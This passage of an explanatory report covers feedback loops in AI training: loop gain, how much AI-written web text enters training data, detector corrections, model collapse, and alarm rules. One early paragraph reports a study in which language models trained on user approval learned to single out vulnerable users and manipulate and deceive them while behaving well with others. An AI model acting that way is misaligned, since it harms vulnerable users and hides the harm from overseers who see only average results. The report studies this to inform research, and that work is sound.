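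The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so if a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner benefits instead. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the unit tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased both accuracy and the drift in users' interests. A method that passes a simple unit test may therefore still fail when users change gradually.

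*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning to maximise approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average across all users could easily hide this behaviour, just as the average gain hid the unstable group of pages in the earlier example.

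A company that tests several models on users and keeps the most engaging one performs a similar selection. It is unknown whether this has led any real assistant to change its users' preferences.

### Measurements from live systems

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a loop. It covers 15 versions of a language model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected recent conversations and used them to build new training data. To select some of the examples, it used models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. Paid annotators supplied the main reward signal, because user behaviour was noisy.

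After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared new versions with a baseline in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. These results show that new models affected users' behaviour, but not how much that behaviour contributed to the next model. The improvements could have come mostly from the annotators' work.

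*CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly adjusts live recommender systems on two large social platforms. In each cycle, the agent reads the system's current performance and a record of its own past decisions and their measured effects, then makes another change. The agent improved engagement and efficiency in A/B tests, but these tests, like Meta's, did not measure loop gain.

No one appears to have published a loop gain for a publicly deployed chat assistant or agent. The closest figure is 0.07, from Gao and colleagues' offline routing experiment.

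A chat company could measure the gain across one update by adapting the two-group experiment described for recommenders. It would give each group a different version of the model, then train a separate successor on each group's conversations and ratings. If one version agrees with mistaken users 10 percentage points more often than the other, and its successor does so 2 points more often than the other successor, the gain for this behaviour would be 0.2.

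The same experiment would fail to measure most of the slower loop through society, because people in the two groups talk to each other and read the same websites, and what they write can enter the training data of every company's models.

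## How much model-generated text returns to training data

To measure how much of a language model's text returns to training data through the web, a developer would need to know how much text on the web comes from models, how much of that text ends up in the training mix, and how much of it the developer's own models wrote. Researchers have made substantial progress only on the first.

### Four measurements of the web

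The main studies all sample web pages and run them through a detector, a program that estimates from patterns in the wording whether a model wrote a text. Three draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text used to train language models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages of all ages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included every language. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covered only English articles and list-style posts with a publication date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead studied new websites, using the Internet Archive's oldest copy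 of each sampled page.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Treatment of detector errors | Generated or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 pages from 49 crawls, January 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram | No correction, but a check against a commercial detector | 10% of pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | No correction | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
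| Graphite | 55,400 articles published January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Measured average error rates below 2% | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Estimated and corrected | 23.6% of pages in August 2026 |

All of these figures are far below the 90% that a 2022 Europol report forecast for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

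Pew's two figures differ because a crawl contains many pages written before ChatGPT. If the detector flags 1% of older pages and 35% of newer ones, an overall rate of 10% means about 26% of the pages are newer. This estimate is rough because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew notes in its methodology that those pages are not a random subset of the web.

The same distinction helps to reconcile two trends. Graphite found that the model-generated share of new articles has been level since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the model-generated share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Even when the share of new articles is level, the share of all pages rises as new pages replace old ones. This doesn't explain why the rise sped up, which may be due to types of page that Graphite left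 out.

### How detector errors bias a raw share

A detector's sensitivity is the share of generated pages it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages it flags. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully generated English texts. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web.

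Suppose models wrote 250 of the 1,000 pages in a crawl. With these error rates, the detector flags 181 of the 250 and 34 of the 750 human-written pages, so the raw share is 21.5% instead of 25%. In an earlier crawl of the same size with 20 generated pages, it flags 15 of them and 44 human-written ones, so the raw share is 5.9% instead of 2%. The detector therefore overstates the earlier share and understates the later one, which makes growth look slower than it was.

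If both error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true share = (raw share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For the later crawl, this gives (0.215 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045) = 0.25.

Nobody can directly measure the false-positive rate on today's pages, because there is no large sample of recent web pages known to be human-written. If the rate had risen to 10%, perhaps because people had picked up the models' wording, the same raw share would mean that models wrote only 18% of pages. Visokay and colleagues assume that each detector's error rates shifted at most once after 2021. Under that assumption, their estimate stays between 22.3% and 24.2% when they vary other parts of the model, but it fell to between 9% and 22% in a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift continuously. Their published interval of 22.9–24.4% therefore greatly understates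 the total uncertainty.

Binoculars, the second detector, had caught 34–73% of generated text in benchmarks, but it flagged only 8–13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Binoculars may be missing a lot of generated web text, or some of Open Pangram's flags may be wrong. All four studies use a detector from the same company, Pangram, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, although Graphite's other two detectors showed a similar trend.

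### Why 10% and 24% can describe the same web

Detector errors explain only a small part of the difference between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues. Correcting Pew's 10% for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5% raises it to 12.6%. Accounting for language makes the difference harder to explain, because Pew studied English pages and Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contain generated or edited text.

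The choice of pages matters more. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excluded 42% of the pages Common Crawl captured. If none of the excluded pages contained generated text, including them would lower their estimate from 23.6% to about 14%. They also removed menus and similar material before running the detector, whereas Pew ran it on all the text on each page.

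Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag about 13–19% of all English captures without text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Different cut-offs could explain the remaining gap. Both studies count edited text, but Pew's procedure flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in Visokay and colleagues' study. Pew's stricter procedure probably misses more of the lightly edited pages. If so, its sensitivity is below 72.5% and Pew's figure needs a larger correction.

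Visokay and colleagues deliberately oversampled well-connected sites, then weighted each type of page by how common it is to correct for this. Pew used a simple random sample, which needs no such weights, so weighting isn't a source of conflict between the two studies.

### Where generated text is concentrated

The two studies agree much better on where generated text appears than on how much of it there is.

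| Type of domain | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 samples | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. In the top tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained text generated or edited by a model. The figure was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers accounted for about four-fifths of the total increase since 2021. Differences in language, page length and type of domain did not explain the gap between tiers.

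The share of model-generated text in a training set can differ from the average for the whole web because developers select which pages to train on. A training set built mainly from well-linked sites might have half the average share. Counting words instead of pages could raise the share, because about 30% of pages with 300 or more words contained text that a model had generated or edited, compared with 15% of pages under 150 words. But a long page can count as edited even if a person wrote most of it.

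### From crawl to training mix

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of training data as "often complex, layered, and opaque", but reports that most developers include a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl. Open projects disclose much more about what happens next. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of language models, describes these steps:

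1. **Filtering.** The developers started with 252.6 billion documents and used simple rules to discard unsuitable ones, including spam and adult content.
2. **Deduplication.** They removed exact copies, then near-identical documents, then passages repeated within documents.
3. **Weighting.** They repeated higher-quality documents so that these made up more of the mix. Web data supplied the majority of the pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first learns.

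None of these steps tests whether a person or a model wrote a document. Deduplication removes copies, but a model can write the same article many times in different words. Language filters don't help either. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a document as English if a language identifier scores it at least 0.65. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that this pipeline gave a score of 0.985 to a page of machine-made nonsense.

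Nepenthes is a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless text. Two crawls used for FineWeb, a public training dataset, had captured 36 of these maze pages. The study searched the part of FineWeb covering those crawls and found one of the pages, so filtering had removed nearly all of this crude text. But a different pipeline kept 93.6% of the code from another tool, even though 66.5% of the code the researchers audited had defects. Fluent text from a modern language model probably survives filtering more often than the maze pages did.

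Some filters may favour generated text. Many developers filter documents with a quality classifier, a small model that scores each one. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier used for OLMo 2 was trained partly on generated instructions as examples of good text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes using the same classifier, along with another trained partly on synthetic text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data.

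Developers also add synthetic data to training sets on purpose, and surveys of the web don't count it. A developer can count this data itself, but outsiders have to rely on what it publishes. Dolezal and colleagues expect generated web text to matter mainly in pretraining, because later stages mostly use newly generated data or data from simulated environments.

To see how these steps combine, suppose models wrote 25% of the text in a crawl, and one developer's models wrote 40% of that, or 10% of the crawl. If filtering halves the weight of generated text, every 100 parts of the crawl shrink to 87.5. The developer's models wrote 5 of those, or 5.7% of the web data. If books, code and other human-written sources then bring the total back to 100, the developer's share is 5% of the training mix. If filtering instead doubled the weight of generated text, the developer's share of the web data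 would be 20/125, or 16%. The 40% is purely an assumption, because none of the four studies identifies whose model wrote a page.

### Why the share is not a gain

A generated share of 5% measures how much of the data came from the developer's models, but not how much the next model would change if the current one wrote differently. Suppose an update makes the current model use a certain phrase in 10 percentage points more of its texts, and the phrase becomes more common by the same amount in the texts from the model that people publish. The phrase then appears in 0.5 points more of the training mix. If the next model's use of the phrase also rises by 0.5 points, the loop gain is 0.5/10, or 0.05.

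The next model may not use the phrase exactly as often as it appears in the training mix. A language model that exaggerated a shift about fivefold, as the classifier in the experiment with faces did, would have a gain of about 0.25 at the same 5% share. If later training on user ratings fixed how often the model used the phrase, regardless of the mix, the gain would be zero. People may also change the gain by publishing only the outputs they like or editing out the phrase.

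Generated text can change the next model even if the feedback loop has no gain. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text scored about twice as high on positive sentiment as other sites and were 33% more similar to one another in meaning. Training on such text could make the next model more cheerful, a lasting shift that the loop could then amplify. Whether the next model also becomes less capable depends partly on how much human-written text remains in the training data.

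### Tracing outputs into later models

A developer could measure this gain more directly with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds to its text. In a simple version, the developer secretly divides words into two random groups that an ordinary model would use equally often, then makes its model choose from the first group 60% of the time. If this text makes up 5% of another model's training mix and that model reproduces the mix's word frequencies exactly, it will choose from the first group about 50.5% of the time. The excess over 50% falls from 10 points to 0.5, which again gives a gain of 0.05.

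The groups are random, like the secret noise that Wager and colleagues added to predictions, so no other trend should favour the first group. Detecting such a small excess takes a lot of text. If word choices were independent, the standard error over 250,000 words would be 0.1 percentage points. A developer who treated anything above 50.3% as a trace would wrongly flag about 0.1% of models that had not been trained on watermarked text, and would miss about 2% of those with the expected excess. Word choices in real text are not independent, so the test would need more than 250,000 words.

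Watermarks are also easy to circumvent, according to Dolezal and colleagues, and editing or paraphrasing can weaken the pattern before the text is crawled. The gain for an arbitrary word preference, such as a watermark, may differ from the gain for a political opinion or a factual error, which later training may correct or reinforce.

Corpus-level detectors need no cooperation from whoever generated the text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a body of text by how far it departs from older human writing on three measures: the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much its predictability varies across several small language models. When the threshold for flagging text was set using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, the method wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, against a target of 5%.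 Setting the threshold with 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in every domain.

The method also recognised text from types of model excluded from its scoring panel. Across four such tests, a generated document scored higher than a clean one in 82–96% of pairs. But each test used only 12 documents of each kind, and the generators were tiny by current standards, with at most 135 million parameters. In another test, which used crude handwritten templates in place of generated text, vocabulary variety alone ranked bodies of text by their share of template text slightly better than the full score did.

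Even an accurate corpus-level detector would not be enough to measure one developer's feedback loop. It could show that models wrote part of a dataset, but it could not identify whose models they were or measure how much a later model learned from that text.

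## How much generated data training can tolerate

Training on the outputs of earlier models can make a new model less accurate or less varied, and the damage can build up if its outputs then train the next model. Researchers call this model collapse, although they disagree about what counts as collapse. The share of generated data alone is a poor guide to the risk, because a training loop that keeps its human data behaves very differently from one that discards it.

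### How repeated fitting loses variety

The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution, or bell curve. We calculate the mean and variance of 100 measurements, then draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance. We fit another curve to the new numbers alone, and repeat. The curve gets narrower as we repeat this, even though the standard formula for the variance is right on average.

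The variance shrinks because the sampling errors multiply. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. The variance typically halves in about 68 rounds with 100 numbers per round, and in about six rounds with 10. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that the expected standard deviation shrinks at least geometrically, and that larger samples slow the process.

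The mean also drifts. If one round's mean is 1 unit too high, the next round's mean will on average also be 1 unit too high, so the loop gain for the mean is exactly 1 and errors never fade. After 100 rounds of 100 numbers each, the expected squared drift equals the variance of the original data.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift, not the shrinking variance, makes the expected distance from the original curve grow without limit. But that expectation averages over many possible runs, including a few in which the variance happened to rise. In a typical run, the variance becomes so small that the mean stops moving, leaving a narrow spike in the wrong place. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for judging collapse by what probably happens in a single run, since a developer of large models can afford only one.

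Rare material disappears first. A phrase that makes up one in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample and gives unseen phrases a probability of zero, the phrase is permanently lost.

### The 2024 experiment and the competing definitions

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in that set, the model then generated the next 64. The generated text formed a dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation of the model on it.

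The paper measures performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations fine-tuned only on generated text lost some of this performance, which the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each new training set also included a random 10% of the original data.

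These conditions were harsher than most developers would choose. The researchers discarded all or most of the original text and generated new text with beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to omit rare wording that the model has learned.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers and sorted them into three families.

| What the definition concerns | What counts as collapse |
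|---|---|
| Error on real data | A catastrophic rise; any rise at all; a rise without limit |
| Range of outputs | Variety shrinks towards zero; distinct types of output vanish or blur together; rare cases vanish; the model produces things that real data would never contain |
| Value of extra data | Error no longer falls with more data in the way it does with real data |

In an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose, fell again and levelled off at 12.5–50% above that of the first model. The models had collapsed under the "any rise" definition but not under the "without limit" definition. Two groups using these different definitions disagreed about whether an image generator had collapsed when its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used the definition based on the value of extra data, which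 can count a model as collapsed even while it works well.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the training data each round with adding new data to the old. Its mathematical model is linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each round, the fitted model generates a new batch of labels with fresh noise, and the next model trains on them.

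If each new batch of data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, so the error can't rise more than about 64% above the first model's.

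The table shows squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column gives the approximate error if all the accumulated data had come from humans.

| Rounds | New batch replaces old data | Larger generated set each round, no old data | Keep everything | Same amount of data, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

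Accumulation prevents runaway error, but the generated data don't improve the model. After 100 rounds, the model is trained on 100 times as much data as the first model and is still less accurate than it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that accumulation alone cannot improve performance from one round to the next.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error at every model size, while accumulating them kept it level or lowered it. Error still rose, though more slowly, when the replacement data grew as fast as the accumulated data, so larger training sets don't fully explain the result. One weakness is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data were generated.

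In an image generator trained on faces, error rose slowly even when generated data were added to earlier data instead of replacing them, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Collapse or Thrive* found no runaway error in three other settings, including language-model fine-tuning, even though the share of real data approaches zero as generated data accumulate. Ott's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proved that in linear regression and the bell-curve example, collapse occurs unless developers keep old data or the amount of data grows fast enough.

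### Why even 1% can matter

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*: even if only 1% of the training data are generated, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model.

Suppose human data average 0, generated data average 1, and generated data make up a share *p* of the total. A model that estimates the average will settle on *p*, with a squared error of *p*², however much data the developer collects. In the paper's regression model, when data are plentiful, generated data similarly add an error of about *p*² times the mismatch between the two sources.

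At a share of 1%, this error is a ten-thousandth of the mismatch. At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 50% a quarter. If the mismatch is 1 and ordinary sampling error is 10/*n* for *n* records, a 1% share makes little difference until the developer has around 100,000 records. Beyond that, adding more data with the same mix brings diminishing returns, which matters to a company that spends heavily on small improvements.

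The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each generation makes new random errors, which partly cancel as data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mismatch, which more data cannot average away, and hold the generated share constant as the dataset grows. They also define collapse differently. The first group proves that error stays bounded, and the second proves that it stops falling. The table above shows both.

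Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so their result also applies to outdated or mislabelled human data. They also found that larger models generally degrade more when the two distributions differ substantially, although this can reverse in models that are very large relative to their data.

### Thresholds for the ratio of generated to human data

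Bertrand and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining is stable. Let λ be the amount of generated data divided by the amount of real data, so λ is 1 when the two are equal. Let *w* be the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type. Retraining returns to that best model after a small disturbance if

λ(1 + *Lw*/α) < 1/2.

Here α measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as its parameters move away from their best values, and *L* measures how much the curvature of the fit can change from one data point to another. If the model can match the data perfectly, *w* is 0 and the condition allows just under one generated item for every two real ones. The limit is lower for types of model that can't match the data as well.

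If *s* is the left-hand side of the condition, the loop gain is at most *s*/(1 − *s*), which reaches 1 when *s* is 1/2. The true gain can be much lower than this bound. In the bell-curve example with unlimited data, the gain for the mean is λ/(1 + λ), which is the generated share of the training data. This gain is 0.5 when there is as much generated data as real data, and it stays below 1 for any finite λ.

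The experiments also show that crossing the limit does not always cause collapse. Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly retrained image generators, keeping the same real images in the training data each time. One model remained stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at every ratio of generated to real images up to one to one. On a set of faces, it was stable when λ was below 0.5. Every model they trained only on its own images deteriorated.

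*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, September 2026) gives a far stricter bound for a growing dataset that receives μ human items for each generated one. The model samples from a fixed list of outcomes at temperature *T*. At *T* = 1, it samples outcomes with the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures make common outcomes more common.

If *T* is 1 and training is almost perfect, their condition becomes

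μ ≥ 2/*q*²,

where *q* is the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. For a *q* of 0.001, this is about two million human items for every generated one. No developer could meet such a requirement with a large vocabulary, but nobody needs to, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary.

Their own equations show this. Let θ be the model's distribution and θ₀ the human one. With perfect training and a temperature of 1, the generated data exactly reproduce the model's distribution and don't push it in any direction. What remains is

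dθ/d*t* = μ(θ₀ − θ),

so any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model back to the human distribution. The figure of two million arises because the proof uses a worst-case limit on the effect of temperature, even in this case where there is no effect. Marchi and colleagues conclude that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, but a sufficient condition cannot establish that.

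Lower temperatures require a minimum ratio of human to generated data. Suppose two outcomes are equally common in human data and *T* is 0.5. Near an even split, sampling doubles any imbalance, so the developer needs more than one human item per generated item to restore the balance. The bound gives 16 in this case. Human data also matters more when training is imperfect. At a temperature of 1, a constant training error can shift the model by up to 1/μ times that error, or ten times the error if there is one human item for every ten generated ones.

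### When models learn from one another

The discussion so far has assumed that each model learns only from human data and its own outputs. In practice, one company's model may learn from another's. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives a simple rule for such networks. The paper draws an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its outputs. A stable source has no incoming arrows because it either supplies human data or is a model that no longer updates.

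Wu and colleagues define collapse as error that becomes unboundedly larger than the error from training on the same amount of natural data. Under their rule, a learning model collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from any stable source, or if it learns, directly or through others, from a model with no such path.

| Model | Learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, stable source | Stable |
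| 2 | None, stable source | Stable |
| 3 | Models 1 and 2 | Does not collapse |
| 4 | Itself | Collapses |
| 5 | Models 2 and 4 | Collapses |
| 6 | Model 3 | Does not collapse |

As in the bell-curve example, nothing corrects model 4's errors, so they accumulate. If model 5 gets half of its data from model 4, it inherits half of each error and a quarter of the squared error, which still grows without limit. A stable source can therefore reduce the damage but not stop it. If models 1 and 2 are frozen, model 6 gets no human data, but it still does not collapse, because everything it learns comes from stable sources through model 3.

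In the terms used earlier for coupled models, an isolated group has an eigenvalue of 1, so its shared errors never fade. Even a small regular supply of human data to model 4 would bring the eigenvalue below 1 and prevent both model 4 and model 5 from collapsing. Adding one arrow can also destabilise a whole network. In another example, a frozen model supplies training data to four others, and when it starts learning from one of them, all five collapse, including one that also trains on human data.

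The rule describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, and it assumes that every arrow carries at least a fixed share of the recipient's data. It doesn't cover how quickly error grows. If model 4 trained on billions of records each round, model 5 might work well for longer than anyone would use it. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of statistical estimators, assuming all models are meant to learn the same distribution.

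### Faithful sampling and bias

Besides random errors, models can make the same error in every generation. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider photographs of female healthcare workers that give no clue to whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. In the training data, 67% of the labels are "nurse". A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". If adding these photographs with their predicted labels doubles the size of the dataset, the nurse share rises to 83%.

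A classifier that samples its answers, choosing "nurse" for a random 67% of photographs, keeps the share of "nurse" labels at 67%. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if the bias of the resulting model's outputs stays close to the bias of its training data. Faithfulness lowers accuracy here, because sampling is right only 56% of the time, while always answering "nurse" is right 67% of the time.

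Suppose that each retraining adds at most *b* to the bias in the data, and that between retrainings people add *m* new human-labelled examples and *k* model-labelled ones. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias never exceeds that of the original human data by more than

*b*(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

This is the loop-gain multiplier discussed earlier, with the gain equal to the generated share *k*/(*m* + *k*). If each retraining adds 1 percentage point, the total stays below 2 points when half of the new data are generated, and below 10 points when 90% are.

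The formula also shows why keeping old data may not be enough. If no new human data arrive, *m* is zero and the bias grows slowly but without limit. With accumulating batches of equal size, a bias of 1 point per generation grows to 2.9 points after ten rounds and 5.2 after 100. A systematic error of this kind may explain the gradual loss of detail in the faces generated in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments.

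In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, feedback remained stable in an image classification task but quickly increased gender bias in one that involved labelling people's roles in pictures. When language models completed toxic prompts, both toxicity and repetition increased, but sampling was much more stable than beam search. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1 when they replaced the training data with generated data. Xie and Hu explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) that low temperatures remove rare cases from the generated text before the next model can learn them.

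### Mixing ratios in pretraining

Recent experiments have tested how much generated text produces the best model after a single round of training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the generated share of a 21-billion-token training set from 10% to 90%. Average test scores rose until the share reached 60–80%, peaking at 16.8, compared with 13.8 for ordinary web text. Every mixture beat this baseline. However, the web text in the mixtures came from a different dataset than the baseline, so the generated text may not account for all of the improvement.

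*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found much lower optimal shares of generated text in training runs on the scale of a trillion tokens, at about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model's optimum could be higher, because 25% was the highest share tested. The proposed explanation is that real text is better but loses value with repetition, so generated text becomes a useful supplement.

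The source of generated text matters at least as much as its share of the training data. A small model that learns from a much better one may improve even if all its data are generated. This is called distillation. It is efficient, but *Continually self-improving AI* notes that the student eventually converges to the teacher's level. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) tested teachers of different quality with a fixed amount of real text. Pretraining on a high-quality teacher's text consistently improved the student, while a medium-quality teacher's text helped less, and only when there was more of it.

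The same study compared training on 90% generated text with training on real text alone, using models of 16 to 51 million parameters. The larger models lost more from the generated text at small and intermediate training budgets, in line with Dohmatob and colleagues' theory. This seems to conflict with the larger optimal share of generated text for the 6-billion-parameter model, but in that experiment the generated text supplemented real text that the model would otherwise have seen repeatedly, whereas here it replaced real text that was still useful.

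None of these experiments measures a feedback loop, because the trained models did not generate training data for later models. A mix that is best for one round of training could still introduce a bias that grows over ten rounds.

### Selecting which outputs to keep

Selecting which generated data to keep can add information that the model lacks. Suppose a model answers 60% of mathematics questions correctly, and a verifier, such as a program that checks the final answer, accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 correct and 4 wrong ones, so 93% of the accepted answers are correct. A model trained on them can then outperform the one that generated them. If the verifier were equally likely to accept correct and wrong answers, the proportion would stay at 60%.

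*DataOrchestra* (2026) shows the effect of selection on pretraining data. Two existing methods that use a model to rewrite web pages performed poorly when the training set contained only rewritten text. The researchers then trained models on 10 billion rewritten and 10 billion raw tokens. When a quality classifier chose the best of each, both methods beat training on raw text alone. When the tokens were chosen at random, the results were less reliable, and one method performed near or below the level of training on raw text alone.

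*From Collapse to Improvement* says that nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated whether selection prevents collapse over many generations. Marchi and colleagues warn that selection can only delay the decline in some cases, that checking takes a lot of resources, and that the result depends on the verifier. Dohmatob and colleagues' result suggests that giving generated data less weight reduces the lasting error but doesn't remove it unless the weight falls towards zero.

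People also select outputs when they decide what to publish, often by taste. Suppose half of all human-written reviews are cheerful, each model reproduces the cheerful share of its training data, and people are twice as likely to publish a cheerful output as a gloomy one. If each model trained only on its predecessor's published reviews, the cheerful share would rise from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% over three generations, and eventually approach 100%. If half of each training set were new human writing, the share would settle at about 64%, and if 90% were new human writing, it would settle at about 52%.

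## Signs that a loop is running away

A loop gain above one is the most direct sign of runaway amplification, but engineers can only estimate it. They need to decide in advance which results would make them act.

### Acting on the upper limit of the gain

Suppose an experiment estimates the gain at 0.85, with a standard error of 0.10. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 0.85 + 1.645 × 0.10, or about 1.01. If the true gain were 1, an estimate of 0.85 or lower would occur about 7% of the time. The experiment therefore can't rule out a loop in which disturbances never fade.

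Engineers could raise an alarm when the estimate is above one, or when its upper limit is. The table shows how often each rule would trigger an alarm in a single check, with the same standard error.

| True gain | Alarm if the estimate is above 1 | Alarm if the upper limit is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.8 | 2% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 87% |
| 1.05 | 69% | 98% |

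The upper limit is the better basis for an alarm because a missed loop keeps growing, while a false alarm usually only leads to another experiment. But with monthly checks, a loop with a true gain of 0.8 would almost certainly cause a false alarm within a year. Halving the standard error to 0.05 would reduce that chance to about 11%. The multiplier 1/(1 − *g*) is already large when *g* is just below one, so a company that can tolerate only a fivefold multiplier should compare the upper limit with 0.8 instead of 1.

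The trend in the gain can give an earlier warning than any single estimate. Suppose four monthly estimates are 0.70, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.83, each with a standard error of 0.05. The upper limit of the last estimate is 0.91, which is still below one. But a straight line fitted to all four rises by 0.044 a month and would reach one about four months after the last estimate. The slope has a standard error of 0.022, so the trend could be due to chance, but at the upper limit of the slope the gain would reach one in about two months.

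Feng and colleagues describe the control chart, a standard tool for repeated checks. It plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic first crosses a control limit. They point out that fast detection matters most where a faulty model can cause serious harm. Engineers can plot the upper limit of the gain on such a chart, but they have to keep running experiments to update it.

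### Slower recovery and larger swings

Some signs of a rising gain appear in ordinary records. Ecologists call them early warning signals and use them to look for tipping points, where a gradual change in conditions makes a system switch abruptly to another state. Near many tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is known as critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) that disturbances then accumulate faster than the system can get rid of them, so its variance rises and each observation becomes more like the one before.

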